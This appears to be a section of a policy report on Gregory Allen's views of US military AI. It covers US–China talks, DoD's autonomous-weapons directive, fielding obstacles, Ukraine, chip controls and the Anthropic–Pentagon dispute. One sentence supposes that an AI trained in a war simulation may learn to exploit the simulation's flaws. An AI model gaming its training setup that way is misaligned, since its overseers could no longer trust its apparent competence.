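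### The 2023 declaration

The United States next tried to get more countries to agree on written norms. In February 2023, in The Hague, it launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The declaration, a political pledge rather than a treaty, says that military AI must comply with international law and that people in a responsible chain of command must answer for its use. Allen had left the government by then, and the State Department led the work.

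Forty-five countries had joined the declaration by mid-November 2023, including at least ten of the partnership's members. China was "notably absent", according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. The total reached 54 by March 2024, when the State Department hosted a first meeting on how to apply the declaration and the participants planned three working groups (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). In October 2024, Deputy Secretary Hicks put the number at close to 60, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024).

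China's absence fits Allen's view that it preferred general appeals over commitments, but this is only weak evidence, because a government can reject a text that Washington drafted and still be willing to talk.

By 2026 the United States was also staying out of such agreements. At an international summit on military AI that February, about a third of the countries present signed a declaration on governing the technology, but the US and China did not (Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026)). A Chinese analyst quoted in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* said that China found terms such as "responsible use" vague and feared that the rules would lock in the West's technological lead. Allen had wanted the world to see that China was the one refusing, but this was harder to argue once Washington had refused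 too.

### US–China talks since 2024

The two governments began to talk about AI in Geneva in May 2024, though not in the way Allen had proposed. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Neither military led its country's delegation. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting was about military uses of AI but drifted into politics and trade because the Americans had sent technical experts and the Chinese had sent diplomats. Allen had predicted a similar problem with going through the foreign ministry.

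The best evidence against Allen's pessimism came that November, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Xi leads the party that controls the PLA, so his commitment carries more weight than the foreign ministry's. But the statement did not provide for inspections or any follow-up between the militaries. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to say so.

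The Geneva channel ended with the change of administration in 2025. Xi's government raised AI when he met President Donald Trump in South Korea that October, but the two sides did not discuss it in depth. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two of the think tank's fellows, urged Trump to have experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice. It also urged him to extend the talks to conventional weapons, including what happens if an autonomous drone ship from one country collides with a ship from the other. Skeptics say any deal would bind the United States more than China. The fellows concede that China has a poor record of keeping promises, including a 2015 agreement on cybersecurity, but they argue that talks also let Washington warn Beijing how it would respond to particular actions.

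Contacts increased in 2026. In May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In September, in Washington, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that the arrangements cannot be enforced or verified. She compares them to the Cold War's voluntary confidence-building measures, which made rivals less likely to misread each other. By that standard, a working channel could help with Allen's early-warning scenario if officials used it within minutes.

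On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had just agreed in Shenzhen that a human must be involved before either country launches a major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). "Involved" could mean that a commander weighs each target, or only that someone approves the operation at the start.

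Allen's broader suspicion that China would call for talks and never hold them therefore looks too pessimistic in late 2026, but his narrower point about the PLA still holds. The two militaries have a direct channel, and DoD and PLA officials met in Washington on November 2 and 3 for their annual talks on crisis communication. Neither DoD's account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), nor the Chinese defense ministry's, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), mentions AI.

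## Allen's views on defense AI after leaving government

Allen joined CSIS in April 2022 and became the founding director of its Wadhwani AI Center. By early 2026 he was a senior adviser there. He announced his departure that April in *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, an episode of the CSIS show he had hosted. According to SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, he now runs Decision Tree Research, a firm that studies the geopolitics of technology, and hosts *The AI Power Podcast*.

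### What DoD's policy on autonomous weapons requires

In 2022, Allen thought that even senior officers misunderstood Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that DoD first issued in 2012. His CSIS paper that year, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, quotes an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone weapons who believed that policy required a human in every decision to fire. A four-star general had said much the same about weapons that kill people. Allen writes that both were wrong. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in DoD policy. The directive allowed the autonomy that the colonel thought it prohibited, and exempted that autonomy from extra review.

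The test is whether a weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. Three weapons show how this works:

| Weapon | What selects the target | DoD category | Extra senior review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | A person, before launch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Software, though the sailor can stop it | Autonomous, human-supervised | No, because defending a crewed ship against such attacks is exempt |
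| Drone that finds and attacks its own targets | Software | Autonomous | Yes |

Missiles are the least obvious case because some lock on to a target only after launch. DoD still treats these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew fires them so that the chosen target is the only one they are likely to find.

Allen's example of the third type is the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. It circles an area for up to nine hours, compares radar signals with a stored library of enemy radars, and dives into a radar that matches. It shows that a weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. Conversely, a hypersonic missile that uses AI to steer is not autonomous under DoD's definition if a person chose its target.

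All these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this means someone has to assess the situation and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, in line with the law of war. The weapon can then operate on its own, without manual control. DoD's Nuclear Posture Review sets a stricter rule for nuclear weapons, requiring human involvement in any decision to use them.

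The senior review comes on top of the normal legal and safety checks. Under the 2012 version, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries had to certify that a weapon met 11 further requirements. Allen thought the best proof of the review's rigor was that no DoD organization had tried to pass it. This is weak proof, because if officers wrongly believed that autonomous weapons were banned, as Allen argues, that alone could explain why nobody applied. Breaking Defense (2023) mentions two other possibilities: no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or DoD had granted waivers.

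Allen asked DoD to settle how the review applies to machine learning, but he did not want a broad rewrite. Developers have to retrain a model whenever conditions change, and a full review each time could make the weapon unusable. He proposed that the reviewers approve the method for collecting new data and testing each update, and list in advance which new features would require another review. He noted that carmakers' software updates are regulated in a similar way.

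### The 2023 revision and the case for a ban

DoD reissued the directive on January 25, 2023. Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) that its core was unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, discussed it with Allen a year later at an event that CSIS published as *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). Horowitz called the revision "mostly a good governance move". He said people outside DoD suspected the department of building "killer robots in the basement", while some people inside thought the policy prohibited autonomous weapons altogether.

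The revision therefore mainly made the rules clearer. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that DoD wanted readers to see the list as exemptions from the review, not as a list of what they could or couldn't do. CNAS (2023) noted that new wording limits the policy to armed platforms, which excludes unarmed surveillance drones. DoD also added a flowchart showing which weapons need review, much like the diagram Allen had asked for. Under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must now approve a weapon before development and again before fielding.

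One of the officials who revised the directive wrote in *War on the Rocks* that myths about it had persisted after the update, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) was still correcting news reports that U.S. policy prohibited these weapons.

Human Rights Watch (2023) understood that the new directive allowed these weapons, and objected. It wants national laws with prohibitions, and says that most countries engaged on the issue, along with the Red Cross, favor a binding international agreement. A directive covers only DoD, not the CIA, which has used armed drones, or police and border agencies. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", which is when the pressure to field an untested weapon would be greatest. These legal points stem from a worry that software may misidentify people in conditions it was not trained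 for, and that it may then be hard to hold anyone responsible.

Allen argues that people can misuse any weapon and that the law of war applies to autonomous ones too. At the 2024 event, he summarized the directive as requiring additional technical and procedural scrutiny for weapons that are "not inherently banned". He also gave a practical reason to want autonomous weapons. If an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, the drone is useless unless it can operate autonomously. A broad ban would also have to exempt missile defenses that dozens of militaries already use.

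Jamming is a good reason to want some autonomous weapons, but it doesn't follow that DoD alone should set the rules. Congress could write the same review into law, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. So far Congress has only required DoD to report changes to the directive within 30 days and, each year through 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The Barrier Removal Board set up by the January 2026 strategy could presumably waive the directive's requirements too, because the directive is not a statute.

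### Why DoD is slow to field AI

Allen's most detailed work on the subject is *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a 33-page CSIS paper from May 2023. He told DefenseScoop (*‘It’s about the DOD’*, 2023) that he had imagined a reader on their first day at the JAIC. He drew on his own time in DoD and on dozens of interviews, many of them anonymous. Such interviews are useful for identifying obstacles but not for measuring them.

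Allen's first question is whether AI would solve the right problem. A program manager should find the bottleneck and then ask if AI can widen it. Allen gives the example of a factory that makes 10 car engines and 100 wheels a month. If AI triples the output of wheels, the factory can still build only 10 cars a month. Similarly, a stealthier fighter may not help much if enemy missiles have destroyed the runways.

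Allen gave the satellite company Maxar as a good example of how to use AI. Maxar estimated that analysts would need 85 years to identify every object in one day's images. AI sorts the images first, and people check the ones that look interesting. This saves analysts' time, the company's scarcest resource, without relying too heavily on the software. Allen was more skeptical of an "AI commander". AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because a simulated game of Go is identical to a real one, but an AI that practices in a war simulation may learn to exploit the simulation's flaws.

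**Data** is the next obstacle. Allen's 2020 primer suggested at least 5,000 labeled images per category, but by 2023 he put the figure for satellite images at tens of thousands. The labels must also be consistent, and the images must show each object from different angles and in different light. Project Maven made an unusually large effort, with 400 people labeling data in eight-hour shifts and a budget of $257 million a year, according to a former official quoted in the paper. Even so, its years of footage from Africa and the Middle East would not be enough for a war somewhere else.

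**Network approval** can stop a working system from reaching its users. Software on DoD networks needs an "authority to operate" (ATO), a formal approval meant to protect against cyberattacks. "These challenges with ATOs are eating us alive," a senior official told Allen. Task Force 59, a Navy unit that uses unmanned boats and AI, avoided much of the problem by keeping its data unclassified and on commercial networks. Allen admired its results but expected them to reach a limit, because its tools would be hard to connect to classified systems later.

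Testing and procurement rules are designed for products that officials can specify in advance. They suit ships better than AI systems, which improve when users try them and report what went wrong. In his statement to the Senate forum, Allen complained that the commands that run military operations have little staff time or money for such trials. Congress appropriates money for particular purposes, so the commands have difficulty spending operating funds on development. The rules also discourage the commands from sharing the operational data that developers need.

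Budgets are split in a similar way. One organization may pay to develop a tool and another to run it, so a tool that users love can still go unfunded. Allen advises program managers to get the organization that will run the tool to budget for it early. He also wanted Congress to fund computing shared across each service, because when each weapons program buys its own, command centers fill up with computers that can't easily exchange data. For a few top priorities, he recommended "programs of record", which have their own mandate and a lasting place in the budget.

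Allen thought DoD was partly to blame for its staff shortages. In his view, it had concentrated on special authority to hire AI experts and paid too little attention to what happened to them once they were hired. Many spent their time fighting the bureaucracy, and the military had few career paths that rewarded technical skill with promotion.

In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth also blames internal barriers, but he lists testing and certification among the things that slow DoD down, whereas Allen wanted to make realistic tests easier to run.

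### What Allen draws from Ukraine

Allen's main evidence that DoD could move faster comes from Ukraine. *Six Questions* describes two volunteer engineers who built software to help soldiers find camouflaged targets. They improved it with the soldiers who used it and had it working at the front within weeks, whereas DoD software routinely takes years. Allen told DefenseScoop that since the Ukrainians used similar technology, much of the difficulty "is not about AI. It's about the DOD."

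He had begun to make this case in 2022, in CSIS's *Across Drones, AI, and Space, Commercial Tech Is Flexing Military Muscle*. Ukrainian troops were dropping $100 grenades from $1,000 commercial drones onto tanks worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Because the drones were cheap, the troops could treat them like ammunition and take risks that no commander would take with an aircraft costing tens of millions. Allen thought the U.S. defense industry was too heavily weighted toward expensive drones, though he did not think cheap ones could replace them, since expensive drones fly farther and carry more.

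Allen valued the speed of commercial companies as much as their prices. When Russia attacked the Starlink satellite network, SpaceX quickly updated the software on more than 2,000 satellites. The AI company Primer retrained its speech recognition on Russian military jargon to search intercepted radio calls. Primer would not say whether Ukraine was using the system, so this shows only what the technology could do. Allen also saw a danger in relying on such companies, because Russia had launched cyberattacks on two of them and their executives were making decisions with military consequences.

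The comparison with Ukraine is not entirely fair. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and can reasonably accept software that sometimes fails. DoD's networks connect forces around the world, and one insecure program could expose many of them. Allen concedes that the approval process exists for good reason. His evidence shows more clearly that the technology was ready than how many of the safeguards DoD could safely drop.

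### The military case for chip controls

In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Allen wrote about the restrictions that year in a CSIS report, *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and returned to them in 2024 with *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The Economist described the two reports as central to U.S. policy, according to SEMICON Taiwan.

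The controls are justified on military grounds, although they fall mostly on civilian companies. The US government had earlier tried to keep chips from China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), while allowing sales to other Chinese buyers, which works only if sellers can tell the two apart. Under a policy called "military-civil fusion", China's government encourages companies and universities to share technology with the PLA, and a chip bought for a commercial data center can also train a military model. If outsiders can't separate military from civilian buyers, the only reliable way to keep the chips from the PLA is to keep them from China altogether.

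The main objection is that such a broad ban gives every Chinese technology company a reason to buy Chinese chips. American companies lose sales that would have paid for research, and Washington loses its leverage once the Chinese products are good enough. In 2026, Allen and his co-host discussed a report that a Shanghai company had begun making immersion lithography machines, which print fine circuits onto chips. This lends the objection some support, but China had been trying to build such machines for two decades, so the controls did not start the effort, though they may have sped it up.

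Enforcement is also difficult. The PLA needs far fewer chips than a large cloud company, so even modest smuggling could supply it. According to another episode of Allen's podcast, Nvidia cut more than half of its authorized customers in Asia to stop chips from reaching China through other countries.

### Autonomous weapons, Maven and the Anthropic dispute

In February 2025, Allen spoke at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. According to its summary of the talk, *Fireside Chat with Gregory Allen* (2025), he described how military AI moved from early work on images and speech to a new focus on AI-enabled autonomous weapons. He emphasized how quickly AI could change military power and how difficult it would be to use AI ethically.

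Two of his last subjects at CSIS concerned AI already in use: Project Maven and DoD's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In March 2026 he interviewed Katrina Manson, who had written a book on Maven, and they discussed how the United States had used it to support Ukraine and in the conflict with Iran (*Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*).

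DoD awarded Anthropic and three competitors contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. It later asked the companies to allow use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to permit use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might prove critical to national defense but current AI was too unreliable to power them.

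Allen's reading of Directive 3000.09 helps explain why the clause mattered. DoD is not publicly known to use Claude in autonomous weapons, but its policy would let it seek approval to do so, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than the government's. If DoD removed those terms, the senior review would still apply, but DoD officials would decide whether a weapon passed.

CSIS published an episode on the dispute, *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*, on February 25, 2026. CSIS advertised "the best arguments for either side", so the episode alone is not evidence that Allen supported one. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also interviewed Allen about Anthropic. Thompson considered the company's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable".

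Two days after the episode, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed DoD to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, bar military contractors from working with it, and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts on March 9. A district court in California granted a preliminary injunction later that month, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation. By September 10, about 90% of DoD's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026).

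The appeals court upheld Anthropic's supply chain risk designation 2–1 on September 25 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The majority accepted DoD's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). A bipartisan group of former officials asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).
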